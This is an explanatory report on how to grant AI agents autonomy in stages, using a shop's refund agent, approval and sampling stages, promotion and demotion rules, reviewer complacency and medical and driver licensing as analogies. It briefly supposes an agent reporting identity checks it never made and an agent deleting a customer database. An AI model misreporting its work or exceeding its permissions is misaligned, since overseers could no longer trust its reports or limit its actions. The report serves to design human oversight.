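A *safety case* is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. It can combine test results with facts about the design. For example, the shop might claim that fewer than one refund in 30,000 goes to the wrong person. Testing this directly would take about 90,000 clean refunds. Instead, the shop could use 1,000 clean trials to show that the agent proposes a wrong payee at most 0.3% of the time. It could then use 300 clean trials of a separate software check, each with a deliberately wrong payee, to show that the check misses at most 1% of them. Multiplying the two limits gives 0.003%, or about one in 33,000, with at least 90% confidence that both limits hold.

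The multiplication is valid only if the check is no more likely to miss the agent's own mistakes than mistakes the testers planted. Two customers with the same name and street could fool both the agent and the check. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Using several programs together made failures rarer, but by much less than if the programs had failed independently, partly because inputs that are hard for one program tend to be hard for the others. A check that compares account numbers is therefore better evidence than a second language model that reads the same complaint.

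A safety case can also reduce how much the shop has to prove about the agent. The British nuclear guidance that Littlewood and Strigini quote never allows operators to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants that need a lower failure rate must have separate protection. For the shop, that means removing the agent's permission to delete the customer database and keeping a backup that the agent can't reach.

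## How are the stages and the rules for moving between them designed?

Removing the agent's access to the customer database deals with one action. The shop still has to decide how closely people should review its other actions. A single level of review would be too strict for writing letters or too loose for paying out $500, so it makes sense to sort the actions into groups first, then give each group its own stage and its own rules for moving up or down.

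### Sorting the agent's actions

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote for companies that deploy agents, lists factors that make an agent's mistakes more harmful. These include work that tolerates little error, access to sensitive data, the ability to change records rather than only read them, and changes that are hard to reverse. It also lists factors that make mistakes more likely, such as complicated tasks, loose instructions and exposure to untrusted websites. The framework is voluntary, but companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes.

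For the refund agent, the first list reduces to whether the shop can undo an action, how many people the action affects, and how much a mistake costs.

| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Reach | Cost of one mistake | Stage for now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending a letter | No | One customer | Usually an annoyed customer | Sampled review |
| Refunding up to $50 | Seldom | One customer | Up to $50 | Sampled review |
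| Refunding $50 to $500 | Seldom | One customer | Up to $500 | Approval |
| Editing the returns page on the website | Yes, in a minute | Every customer who reads it | Possibly thousands of dollars | Approval |
| Closing an account | In part | One customer | That customer's future orders | Drafting |

The returns page shows why reversibility isn't enough on its own. A clerk can restore the old text in a minute, but if the agent's version promises refunds with no time limit and nobody notices over a weekend, the shop may have to honour the promise. A $50 refund is hard to reverse, but a mistaken one costs the shop little. IMDA is a little inconsistent about this. It gives payments as an example of irreversible actions that may need a person's approval, but it also describes a looser arrangement that suits the shop better, in which people approve only payments above a set amount.

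IMDA also suggests requiring human approval when an agent does something unusual, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. The refund agent could issue a $40 refund on its own in most cases but ask a clerk first if it would be the third refund to the same address that month.

Some schemes use fewer, broader levels. In the FedScoop article *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys*, the consultant Gleb Tsipursky proposes three for US government agencies. At the first level, the system reads and advises, and at the second, it takes reversible actions in a tightly limited environment. The third covers all consequential actions, including running code on live systems and writing to outsiders without review. This scheme is easy to remember, but it would put the refund agent's letters on the same level as access to a sensitive network.

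Software can also sort actions one at a time. By default, the coding agent Claude Code asks its user to approve every command and file change. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes an alternative in which a classifier, a program that assigns things to categories, checks each action just before it runs for destructive behavior such as mass deletion of files. This method can handle actions that nobody listed beforehand. But the classifier can misjudge an action, so the operator also has to measure its error rate.

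Fine sorting also leaves less evidence about each skill. If 1% of the shop's 200 daily refunds involve gift cards, it takes 25 days to collect 50 gift-card cases. A shop that gives every small skill its own stage may never learn enough about the rare ones to move them to another stage.

### What a stage has to specify

A stage needs more than a name and a spending limit. The shop has to write down what lets the agent in, what it may do there, who reviews it, what test it must pass to move on, who can authorise the move, what sends it back, and when the permission runs out. Here are two stages for refunds of up to $50, with invented figures:

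| | Acting with approval | Sampled review |
|---|---|---|
| Entry conditions | The agent's drafts passed an earlier test, and the billing system enforces the $50 limit | The agent passed the test at the approval stage |
| Permitted actions | Proposes refunds; the system pays when a clerk approves | Pays one refund per order, up to $10,000 a day in total |
| Review | A clerk checks every refund, and a second clerk independently decides ten a day | A clerk reads ten refunds a day, chosen at random |
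| Promotion test | At most eight errors in a month's 300 double-checked refunds | None |
| Authorizer | Head of customer service | Head of finance |
| Demotion trigger | More than five errors in the latest 50 double-checked refunds | More than five errors in the latest 50 sampled refunds, or any payment to a stranger |
| Expiry | Six months, or a change of model | Three months, or a change of model |

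The promotion test allows up to eight errors in 300 because a mistake costs at most $50 and that result is still enough to rule out an error rate above 5% with 95% confidence. The shop sets the error limit and the sample size in advance.

There is no test for leaving sampled review, because the shop has little reason to leave it. Ten reviews a day at $2 each cost $20, and without them the shop would lose its best way of noticing that the agent had got worse.

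The authorizer should be someone who answers for the losses and gains little from the time saved. A supplier fails this test, and so may a manager whose bonus depends on cutting staff hours. IMDA's rule of thumb is that people shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves, so a clerk who can refund only $50 can't let the agent refund $500. Tsipursky would require every agent to have an "authority statement" that lists its credentials, the networks and data it can reach, and what it can do without approval. Senior officials would then approve any increase in an agent's authority as carefully as they approve access to sensitive systems.

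Unlike demotion, expiry doesn't require anything to go wrong. The permission lapses unless somebody reviews recent evidence and renews it. This protects the shop from changes too slow to set off an alarm, and from the common case where the person who approved the permission has left and nobody else remembers why it exists. Switching to a new model ends the permission early because much of the old evidence may no longer apply.

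An operator can also roll out a single stage gradually. IMDA recommends starting with trained or experienced users, a short list of secure tools, or lower-risk internal systems. The shop might let the agent handle small refunds on its own for one branch before extending this to the others.

### The Digital Apprentice

Feng and colleagues describe levels of autonomy but not how an agent should move between them. Weber and Taneja (2026) propose a rule for this in *The Digital Apprentice*. It differs from the rule in their paper on consecutive clean approvals, discussed earlier.

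Their agent is assigned a tier separately for each skill. It first observes a professional at work and produces nothing. Once a person authorises it, it writes drafts in isolation, and a supervisor reviews them all. At the next tier, its outputs are meant for real use, but a person approves each one before it takes effect. At the top tier, it works alone under software monitoring, and a person steps in only for exceptions.

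To promote a skill after the first drafting tier, the system divides the agent's outputs into consecutive batches, or *windows*, that don't overlap. It works out the correction rate for each window, then checks four conditions:

1. The latest correction rate is lower than the rate three windows earlier.
2. The latest rate is no higher than a fixed limit.
3. If the organisation has a validated way to score quality, a set share of the latest outputs score above a threshold.
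4. A person has explicitly authorised the promotion, and the system has recorded it.

The agent can't promote itself. Demotion needs no authorisation, and the system moves a skill down automatically if its correction rate rises above a second limit or if the agent's inputs look too unfamiliar. To move up again, the skill has to meet all the conditions again and get a new authorisation.

Suppose the shop uses windows of 50 refunds and a correction limit of 5%. Clerks correct ten refunds in the first window, then seven, five and two, so the correction rate falls from 20% to 14%, 10% and 4%. The last rate is lower than the first and below the limit, so if the shop has no quality score, the agent needs only a signature to move to the next stage.

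But two corrections in 50 are consistent with a true correction rate as high as about 12%, using the same kind of 95% limit that the shop applied to its clean record. The first three windows add little evidence, because the agent was worse then. The system also checks again after every window, so a mediocre agent gets many chances to pass. An agent whose true rate stays at 10% meets the first two conditions in about one check in ten, and has a 68% chance of meeting them at least once in ten checks.

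At 200 refunds a day, all four windows would also fit into one day, so the shop could promote the agent that evening based on a single day's complaints. Weber and Taneja leave the window size to the user, and a busy operator should set a minimum time as well as a minimum number of cases.

An agent that needs no corrections from the start can never satisfy the first condition, because its correction rate can't fall below zero. More generally, the condition penalises agents that are already good, as this table shows for agents whose true rate stays the same. The last column replaces "lower than" in the first condition with "no higher than".

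| True correction rate | Chance of meeting conditions 1 and 2 at one check | The same, with "no higher than" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 27% | 73% |
| 4% | 36% | 53% |
| 10% | 10% | 11% |

As written, the rule is more likely to pass an agent that needs correcting 4% of the time than one that needs it 1% of the time. Changing two words would fix this. The shop could also drop the first condition, which Weber and Taneja include to detect genuine improvement. Looking for improvement is sensible with an apprentice, but the shop is deciding how much to trust the agent it has now, and an agent that has improved a lot may still be bad.

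Weber and Taneja work for Pheo, a company that is building a system of this kind, and they tested only part of it. In their pilot, a Qwen model answered 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, and a Gemma model scored the answers from 0 to 1 on six qualities. The average score was 0.717 when the system only retrieved passages from a professional's documents, and 0.957 after it turned those documents into explicit guidance on method and style. No agent moved up or down a tier, so the pilot doesn't show whether the promotion rule picks out agents that deserve promotion. Weber and Taneja say the pilot illustrates the mechanism and doesn't establish a general result, and they report no confidence intervals.

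One result from the pilot bears on the third condition. When the prompts moved to a new topic, the average fell only from 0.957 to 0.930, but the score for giving a clear and realistic next step was 0.770. (Choosing among drafts differently, and sometimes merging them, brought it back to 0.905.) An operator that sets a quality threshold only on the average could easily miss such a drop, so it would do better to set a minimum for each quality it cares about.

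### How much a clerk's approval is worth

A correction rate depends on the clerks as well as the agent. If the agent gets 8% of refunds wrong and the clerks miss half of those errors, the correction rate is 4%, which is under the 5% limit.

A clerk whose attention fades can even make an agent appear to learn. Suppose the agent gets 20% of refunds wrong in all four windows. The clerk catches every error in the first window, 70% in the second, half in the third and a fifth in the fourth. The recorded error rates are 20%, 14%, 10% and 4%, exactly as in the earlier example. The agent has met the first two conditions without improving, and a reviewer couldn't distinguish this case from the earlier one using the log alone.

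People who supervise a machine that is usually right tend to check it less carefully. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call this *automation complacency*. It is a particular problem for promotion rules because the better the agent performs, the less reason clerks have to check its refunds closely, so they have the most reason to relax while the agent is qualifying for promotion. Weber and Taneja acknowledge this weakness and say that an organisation should monitor its reviewers' engagement.

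A high volume of requests has a similar effect. According to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests. This could be because users are careful and the agent rarely asks for anything unwise, or because users approve almost everything. The developer Simon Willison thinks asking people to click "OK" every few steps clearly won't make them behave safely. The software company GitLab goes further in its advice on giving agents autonomy, arguing that a checkpoint where nobody really checks anything is worse than none because it creates false confidence. This claim may be too strong for the shop, where half-attentive clerks still catch half the errors, but it holds for a clerk who catches nothing.

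The most direct check is to plant errors among the agent's proposals, which Hsu and colleagues do to tell real approval from reflex. The shop can also use the share that clerks catch to correct its figures:

- estimated error rate = observed correction rate ÷ share of planted errors caught

Suppose the shop plants two errors a day for 20 days, and the clerks catch 20 of the 40. If the observed correction rate is 4%, the estimated error rate is 4% ÷ 0.5, or 8%. With only 40 planted errors, the share that clerks catch could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 66%. Even if the 4% is exact, the true error rate could therefore be from about 6% to 12%, a range entirely above the shop's limit.

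Planted errors have to resemble the agent's own mistakes. A clerk will probably notice a $4,000 refund for a $40 vase but may still miss a second claim for the same vase. The software also has to block a planted refund if a clerk approves it. Clerks who know about the tests may look harder, which is welcome but means the shop should keep planting errors for as long as it relies on the clerks.

Correction rates can also make an agent look worse than it is. One clerk may rewrite every letter that says "Hi" without changing the refund. If the shop counts those rewrites as corrections, it will hold back an agent whose decisions are fine. Clerks should therefore record why they changed something.

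IMDA recommends regular audits of human oversight and training reviewers to recognise common failures, such as an agent relying on an outdated policy. It also advises keeping approval requests short and including context, because people won't read long logs. Sometimes reviewers should be able to edit the agent's plan, not just approve or reject it. According to MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026), the framework's second version, from May 2026, drew on feedback from more than 60 companies and added guidance on automation bias, or over-trust in an automated system.

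### What experienced users do

Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code measured the change in supervision mentioned earlier. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

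Experienced users approve more but also interrupt more, which simple complacency would not explain. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic also cautions that some newcomers may not yet have changed Claude Code's default setting, which asks for approval, and that experienced users may be attempting harder tasks that need more of their input.

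The study counted interruptions but didn't measure how many mistakes users caught or missed, so it can't show that the experienced users supervised better. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in only about a third of interruptions. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users interrupted because they had enough help to continue alone.

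Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, some form of human involvement was visible in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the records sometimes mislabeled actions as having human involvement. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

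Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells the agent, so it benefits if customers let the agent run, but the evidence on tired reviewers supports the same conclusion. Anthropic argues that the important thing is whether people can monitor the agent and intervene effectively.

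Monitoring works better for programming than for refunds. A programmer can watch an agent for 20 minutes, stop it when it makes a mistake, run the program to see what is broken, and restore yesterday's version. A refund goes out in a second, before a clerk can interrupt the agent. Anthropic notes that the shift from approval to monitoring may be slower in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. For one-step actions that nobody can reverse, the shop needs to require approval or set a low spending limit.

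The agent can also stop itself. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. The shop's promotion rule would discourage such questions if it counted each one as a failure, because an agent that guesses would look better than one that asks. GitLab suggests tracking how often an agent hands work back and whether the same kind of problem recurs, but it warns against treating a rise in requests for help as failure. The shop could record questions separately from failures and have a clerk mark each one as necessary or not.

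### Moving an agent back

Weber and Taneja make demotion automatic and promotion manual, which seems right. If the system wrongly demotes the refund agent, the shop pays for some unnecessary reviews, which cost $400 a day if all 200 refunds are reviewed. Waiting for a manager to come back from holiday before demoting a bad agent would let the losses continue.

The error rate that triggers demotion should be well above the maximum allowed for promotion, or the agent will move back and forth between stages. If an agent has a steady error rate of 4% and is measured in windows of 50 tasks, chance alone will push its measured rate above 5% in about a third of windows. Its measured rate will exceed 10% in only 1.4% of windows, whereas an agent whose true rate has risen to 20% will exceed 10% in about 95% of them. Setting promotion at 5% and demotion at 10% would therefore catch a serious decline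 quickly and seldom react to noise.

*The Digital Apprentice* uses the correction rate to trigger demotion, which leaves a gap at the top tier, where people review only exceptions. Errors in ordinary outputs go uncorrected there, so the rate falls however well or badly the agent performs. Automated quality checks continue, but a language model that scores the outputs may miss the same errors as the agent. With the shop's ten random reviews a day, the correction rate still reflects human checks of ordinary outputs.

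But sampling is slow. At ten reviews a day, a window of 50 takes five days to fill, and the agent pays 1,000 refunds in that time. If it suddenly starts getting 20% wrong, the shop makes 200 bad payments, worth up to $10,000, before the window is full. Demoting the agent at the sixth error instead would take about three days on average and limit the loss to around $6,000. To reduce the loss further, the shop needs signals that don't depend on clerks, such as a jump in the daily total or in the number of customers who write back.

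Some events should prompt a response immediately, before anyone has measured an error rate. One payment to a stranger may reveal a way to steal from the shop, and it is just as serious if another 49 refunds are correct. IMDA suggests matching the response to the alert, so that people review minor alerts at a scheduled time, while a serious one halts the agent until someone has looked at it. After a halt, the shop can require approval again for only the affected skill, without changing how the agent handles letters.

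Under Weber and Taneja's rule, a good agent can also get stuck after demotion. Suppose the system demotes an agent because a new product line makes the complaints it handles look unfamiliar, although its answers are all correct. To return, the agent has to show a falling correction rate, but its rate is already zero. This is another reason to reword the first condition.

Demoting the agent also requires people who can review its decisions. If the shop has moved its clerks to other work, restoring approval for 200 refunds a day creates a queue, and the manager will be tempted to switch approval off again. Clerks who haven't settled a complaint for a year may also be worse at spotting a bad decision. IMDA warns that staff can lose basic operational knowledge as agents take over entry-level tasks. From the beginning, the shop could have clerks settle a few complaints a day without the agent's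 help, which would keep them in practice and provide answers to compare with the agent's.

### Who has to justify a change

In *The Digital Apprentice*, an agent that meets every numerical condition keeps its current level of autonomy until a person authorises more. At GitLab, by contrast, once a step in the work has passed an explicit threshold, the question at regular reviews is "why hasn't autonomy widened here?", and somebody has to justify keeping the restriction.

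GitLab's rule addresses the cost of continuing to review an agent that rarely fails. In the earlier shop example, a review costs $2, an uncaught failure costs $500, and clerks catch 80% of failures. If the agent fails once in 1,000 refunds, each review saves an average of $0.40, so the shop loses $1.60 per review. At 200 refunds a day, that comes to about $117,000 a year. Nobody complains about the loss because the reviews look prudent, and a manager who approves the promotion takes the blame if the agent then fails.

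Now suppose the shop promotes an agent that really fails 2% of the time. Each skipped review saves $2 but loses $8 on average, so the shop loses $1,200 a day. If it notices within a month, the mistake costs about $36,000, much less than a year of needless reviews. If it takes a year to notice, the cost is $438,000. So GitLab's default makes sense where errors show up quickly and the shop can restore approval at once. Otherwise, the more cautious default makes sense.

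The threshold matters more under GitLab's rule. GitLab advises setting an accuracy or success rate over "enough instances", but doesn't say how many are enough. If the shop used a single window of 50 with a 5% limit, an agent with a true rate of 10% would probably meet the threshold eventually, and a clerk who doubted the agent would then have to argue against promoting it even though it had passed. Under Weber and Taneja's rule, the person who signs can refuse without proving anything. But this safeguard depends on that person's attention, and a manager who gets a promotion request every week, always with good figures, may approve by reflex just as a clerk does. It would help to show the manager the ten worst cases and the share of planted errors caught, as well as the correction rate.

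GitLab illustrates its approach with an unnamed company whose engineers couldn't keep up with reviewing code changes written by agents. The company's first AI reviewer was noisy and sometimes wrong, so the engineers stopped trusting it. The company then tried commercial tools with a few teams and, after the tools caught problems people had missed, extended them to more teams. Later it let an agent attempt a fix for each problem before a person saw it, though a person still did the final check. GitLab gives no error rates, so the example illustrates the method more than it shows that the method works.

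IMDA doesn't say whether companies should have to justify keeping human review or removing it. It leaves thresholds to each company, but its checkpoints for high-stakes and irreversible actions imply that some actions should keep a person's approval however good the agent's record is. The shop can use both defaults, depending on the action. For letters and $50 refunds, anyone who wants to keep full review after a fair test should have to say why. For $500 refunds and account closures, the agent should keep asking for approval until the head of finance decides otherwise.

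## How far can an AI agent be treated like a human trainee?

The shop already has a way of deciding when a new clerk may pay refunds alone. The clerk watches a colleague for a week, handles easy complaints while somebody checks them, and gets a higher limit after a few months without trouble. Weber and Taneja call their agent an apprentice, and the shop may want to promote its refund agent in the same way. It should first understand why the method works for people. Driving and medicine are useful comparisons because both have written rules for reducing supervision.

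### Learning to drive

American states license young drivers in steps, under a system called *graduated driver licensing*. *Should We Require Licensing Tests and Graduated Licensing for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (Sivak and Schoettle, 2015) describes its three usual phases. A learner's permit allows driving only under supervision. A restricted licence allows driving alone, though generally not at night, and most states forbid phone use at this stage. A full licence removes these limits for drivers who complete the earlier phases without a major failure. The theory is that steering and braking take up most of a beginner's attention, and that some months of easy driving free up attention for harder conditions, such as a dark road.

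In a Cochrane review, Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling (2011) found that 16-year-olds' crash rates fell by a median of about 15% in the first year of graduated licensing. But Masten, Foss and Marshall (2011) compared fatal crashes across US states and found that, where states had strong systems limiting both night driving and passengers, the rate was 26% lower for 16-year-olds and 12% higher for 18-year-olds. Some teenagers may wait until 18 to avoid the rules, then start with little practice. The restrictions may also work mainly by keeping 16-year-olds off the road at dangerous times, without making them much better drivers. Similarly, if the shop's losses stay low while the agent can pay only $50, the limit may be the reason, and the shop could wrongly conclude that the agent has good judgment.

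Supervised driving also poorly predicts how safely learners will drive in their first weeks alone. Learners seldom crash with an adult beside them, but crash far more often once they drive alone. Mayhew, Simpson and Pak (2003) followed new drivers in Nova Scotia and found that their crash rate fell fastest over the first six months of driving alone.

### Learning to practise medicine

Medical training reduces supervision one task at a time. The Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate proposed in 2005 that it should revolve around *entrustable professional activities*. These are units of work, such as admitting a patient or delivering a baby, that a supervisor can hand over once a trainee has shown the necessary competence. For each activity, the trainee has one of five levels of supervision:

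| Level | What the trainee may do | Nearest arrangement for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watch | Shadow mode, though the agent also records a decision |
| 2 | Do the task with the supervisor in the room | Acting with approval |
| 3 | Do the task with a supervisor close by, who comes if needed | Paying alone, but asking a clerk when unsure |
| 4 | Do the task unsupervised | Full autonomy |
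| 5 | Supervise others doing the task | None |

A trainee can be at level 4 for admitting patients with pneumonia and still at level 2 for spinal taps. The fifth level, supervising others, has no counterpart for the refund agent. *Postgraduate General Practice Training Under Early Clinical Responsibility*, a review of general practitioner training, argues that AI can't supervise clinicians because supervision requires contextual judgement, ethical responsibility and legal accountability.

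Kennedy, Regehr and colleagues (2008) found that when supervisors decide whether to let trainees work alone, they consider the trainees' successes, but also whether they know their limits, report their work truthfully, and are conscientious. A trainee who admits to not having checked the patient's potassium is easier to trust than one who guesses at the result, even if the second knows more medicine. The shop can check its agent's truthfulness in a similar way, by having software look for a matching entry in the record of tool calls when the agent reports that it verified a customer's identity. An agent that reports checks it never made should stay at the approval stage even if its refunds are correct.

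### Skills that people acquire together

Both systems depend on facts about people that examiners rarely have to check. People's skills tend to develop together, so a test of some is evidence of the others. Experience carries over from easy conditions to harder ones, and anyone old enough to apply has ordinary common sense. The person who passes the test is the same person who later does the job, and can be held accountable for what happens there.

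An agent that has one skill may lack others that a human trainee with that skill would usually have. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could run hundreds of experiments but couldn't tell when one was too small to support a conclusion. Entrustment handles this better than a driving licence does, because a supervisor judges each activity separately. But a single activity still requires many skills. Treating a child's asthma includes noticing that the child seems frightened of a parent, which a supervisor doesn't need to put on a human trainee's checklist. The shop's seven-skill profile of its agent is a sensible response, but it covers only the skills that someone thought to list.

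### Daytime miles and night driving

In 2015, Sivak and Schoettle asked whether self-driving vehicles should go through graduated licensing and concluded that its logic doesn't apply to them. Beginners are banned from using phones because their attention is limited, which isn't a concern for a computer even in its first mile. Driving at night requires sensors that work in low light, and no amount of daytime driving supplies them. The same goes for snow. At the time, Google's test cars had driven about 1.2 million miles, and the company had no near-term plans to offer them where it snows. In their view, a vehicle either has the hardware and software for a situation or doesn't, and if it doesn't, experience elsewhere won't help.

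They still see a use for restricted licences. If a manufacturer is confident in its vehicle except at night and in snow, the vehicle could be tested in the remaining conditions and receive a provisional licence that excludes those two. After an upgrade, it could get the full licence by passing the unrestricted test. The months it had spent driving in easier conditions would not count towards the full licence.

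The refund agent's trouble with gift-card orders fits this account. If the agent can't see gift-card balances, it can pay a thousand ordinary refunds and still get those orders wrong. Once the seller connects the missing data, the shop can test the agent on gift-card orders that afternoon and has no reason to impose a waiting period first.

Sivak and Schoettle rely on reasoning rather than crash data, and their all-or-nothing view of ability is too strong for software that learns from examples. For example, a vision program trained mostly on daytime pictures will usually recognise some pedestrians at night and miss others. Sivak and Schoettle say machine learning may be essential to building these vehicles without contradicting their argument, but they don't explain how the argument would apply to an agent that keeps learning after deployment.

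An agent whose model, instructions and memory stay fixed does not get better at handling refunds with practice, so the approval stage serves only to give the shop evidence about the agent and limit the shop's losses. An agent that keeps a memory, or whose developer retrains it on the clerks' corrections, can improve with practice. For example, it may learn from refunds on $40 vases that a certain courier crushes parcels, then correctly apply this to a refund request for a $400 lamp.

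The agent can also learn things that are true only of easy cases. Hardly anybody forges a photograph to get $40, so the agent may learn to accept a photograph as proof. If the shop then raises the limit to $500, forgery becomes more profitable, and the agent's experience makes it easier to fool. A human clerk could make this mistake too, but most would expect more fraud when there is more money to steal. Learning also changes the deployed configuration, so the agent's old record is weaker evidence of how it will perform, just as practice begins to improve its work. Before raising the limit, the shop should freeze the current version and test it on old $500 complaints, including all the frauds its clerks have caught.

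### What being sixteen tells the examiner

A human driving test is short and covers little. In *Using a Driving Test as a Safety Metric* (2020), Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of self-driving cars, explains why this is acceptable for people. Examiners check applicants' eyesight, basic skills and knowledge of the rules, but don't test how they respond to a burst tyre, failed brakes or another car running a red light. They can leave this out because applicants must also prove they are at least 16, however well they drive. Being 16 is a proxy for being able to handle ambiguity, becoming more careful when a situation is unclear, and understanding consequences.

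Human applicants can show they are old enough to drive, but Koopman doesn't know how anyone would check that a car's judgement is at least as mature as a 16-year-old's. Even the parts of the driving test that look easy are harder to apply to a machine. If a truck breaks down in the only lane, a sensible driver eventually crosses the double yellow line to get past, which breaks the usual rules. Sivak and Schoettle ask whether a self-driving car should pass its test by obeying the traffic laws or by breaking them as people do. They also point out that no US state tested whether applicants could recognise things like a flooded road or a fallen power line, presumably because all humans can.

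Those examples are dated, since current models can describe a flooded road. But passing the usual test is still poor evidence that a machine has judgement, and Koopman's argument depends only on that, not on machines lacking judgement. Part of his case is that machine learning systems are bad at recognising situations they can't handle. The Princeton team's results support this for most of the agents it tested on airline tasks, because their confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

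Suppose a customer writes that the vase arrived broken and cut her daughter's hand. A clerk who had learned only the refund rules would still tell a manager. The agent might refund $40 and close the complaint, which would pass every test the shop has run so far. The shop can add tests for this, using perhaps fifty complaints that each contain something unusual, such as an injury, a threat or an order placed by someone who has since died. It will still miss some kinds of unusual complaint, because it never had to list them when training people.

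Koopman would add evidence about how the developers built the system. He points out that aircraft makers design a plane carefully and then use tests to confirm that the design process worked, rather than establishing safety by flying the plane to see whether it crashes. This approach is harder to apply to an agent built on another company's language model, because the shop can inspect the ordinary software around the model, such as the part that rejects payments to the wrong account, but not how the model came to behave as it does.

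### Whose licence, and who answers for it

Medical boards can leave long gaps between tests because doctors change slowly. Mahajan and Bates (2025) point out in *Clinical artificial intelligence* that clinical AI is not static, since models evolve as data accumulate and developers release updates. A licence for an agent would therefore have to lapse when the agent changes, much as the shop's permissions expire when the model changes.

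Punishment also works differently for an AI agent. A driver who causes a crash can lose their licence, pay damages or go to prison, and knowing this makes people more careful when nobody is testing them. Suspending an agent protects customers from its next mistake, but the shop shouldn't count on the threat of suspension to make the agent careful, and the agent has no money to pay damages. Deterrence therefore has to work on people, such as the seller who set up the agent or the manager who approved its promotion.

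The law is unsettled on who is accountable for an AI agent's actions. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* finds that existing frameworks for clinical AI don't clearly define how oversight should change as autonomy grows, or who is accountable when an action supported by AI harms a patient. Blaming the supervising clinician is fair only if the clinician can really supervise. According to a commentary that Duke Health summarises, this requires knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical way to intervene. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, argue that review in health care often becomes cursory, reflexive approval, partly because reviewers lack time.

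### A medical licence for software

The most developed version of the trainee comparison comes from Bressman, Shachar, Stern and colleagues (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*. The FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks such as classifying high-risk lung lesions. A general-purpose language model can do many tasks, and one company may build it, a second adapt it and a third extend it. Bressman and colleagues propose to license such systems much as states license clinicians. The University of Pennsylvania's health-economics institute, Penn LDI, published their comparison, which this table condenses:

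| Part of the licence | Human clinician | Clinical AI |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Degree, board examinations, supervised training | Tests of set competencies, then a supervised pilot in an accredited health system |
| Scope | Approved services, patients and degree of autonomy | Approved functions, patients and degree of autonomy, with rules for supervising each function |
| Local permission | Hospital grants privileges and can suspend them | Hospital committee checks the system on site and can switch it off |
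| Retesting | Continuing education and periodic tests | Updated benchmarks every year, plus reports on clinical performance |
| Discipline | Fine, retraining, suspension or loss of licence | Probation, required fixes, suspension or loss of licence, with a public database |
| Liability | Clinician, health system or manufacturer | Supervising clinician and institution for restricted licences and riskier functions; developer as autonomy grows |

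Much of this holds despite the objections about transfer and common sense, because the scope is specific and the supervised pilot produces evidence from real patients. The choice of what to license is less convincing. According to *FDA approval for AI isn’t working. What about medical licenses instead?* (Trang, 2025), the developer would receive a licence for the base model. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on the same games show how much a harness can change what one model does, so a licence for the model alone would cover many agents that nobody had tested. The hospital's own check would fill part of this gap. The FDA takes a better position in its discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Manufacturers would have to evaluate the finished device and not just the model inside it, as Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion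 Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains. A yearly retest is also too slow if the supplier updates the model every month.

Under the liability rule, moving a system to greater autonomy would shift some liability from the hospital to the developer. This would give the hospital a reason to hurry the move if it could decide alone, but if the developer had to agree, it would have a financial reason to refuse when the evidence was weak.

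*A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, 2026) applies the idea to agents that treat patients without a clinician reviewing each case. Bergman described to Penn LDI how this might work in a rural clinic that has lost its doctors. The agent would first have to score at or above the human median on all three steps of the US medical licensing examination. It would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. Its first licence might let it take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe, and would need renewal every year or two.

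Koopman's objection applies to the examination. A medical student with a median score has also spent years around patients, and the exam tests a sample of what the student learned in that time. An early version of ChatGPT achieved a passing score in 2023, according to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026), but that score did not justify letting it treat patients. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from a long supervised period. If clinicians review 300 patients and find no serious error, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 1%.

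The FDA makes a similar comparison in its discussion paper. It reasons that nobody tests clinicians on every situation they might meet, so generative AI could also face a structured examination followed by confirmation in practice. Koopman would reply that examiners can skip most situations only because the candidates are human. The FDA has partly anticipated this objection, since its examination would also test whether a system recognises safety problems and passes them to a person, and whether it performs well across different populations. The paper sets no policy, and it has drawn more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

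### What the editors wanted settled

Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) wrote a sympathetic editorial, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, which ran alongside the licensing proposal in the same journal. They like the proposal's flexibility, since some tasks need more supervision than others and models change over time. But they think a central regulator would still have to assess each model's particular dangers before anyone deploys it. They also ask who would be liable for errors, and whether medical boards could acquire enough expertise to judge AI.

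Bressman and colleagues partly answer the first point, because they would keep the FDA's role in assessment before release. Liability is harder. They set out in a table who should pay, but only in broad terms, and a patient harmed by a wrong dose may face a hospital, a developer and a model supplier that all blame one another. Boards could hire experts, but they would have to judge systems that change much faster than doctors do.

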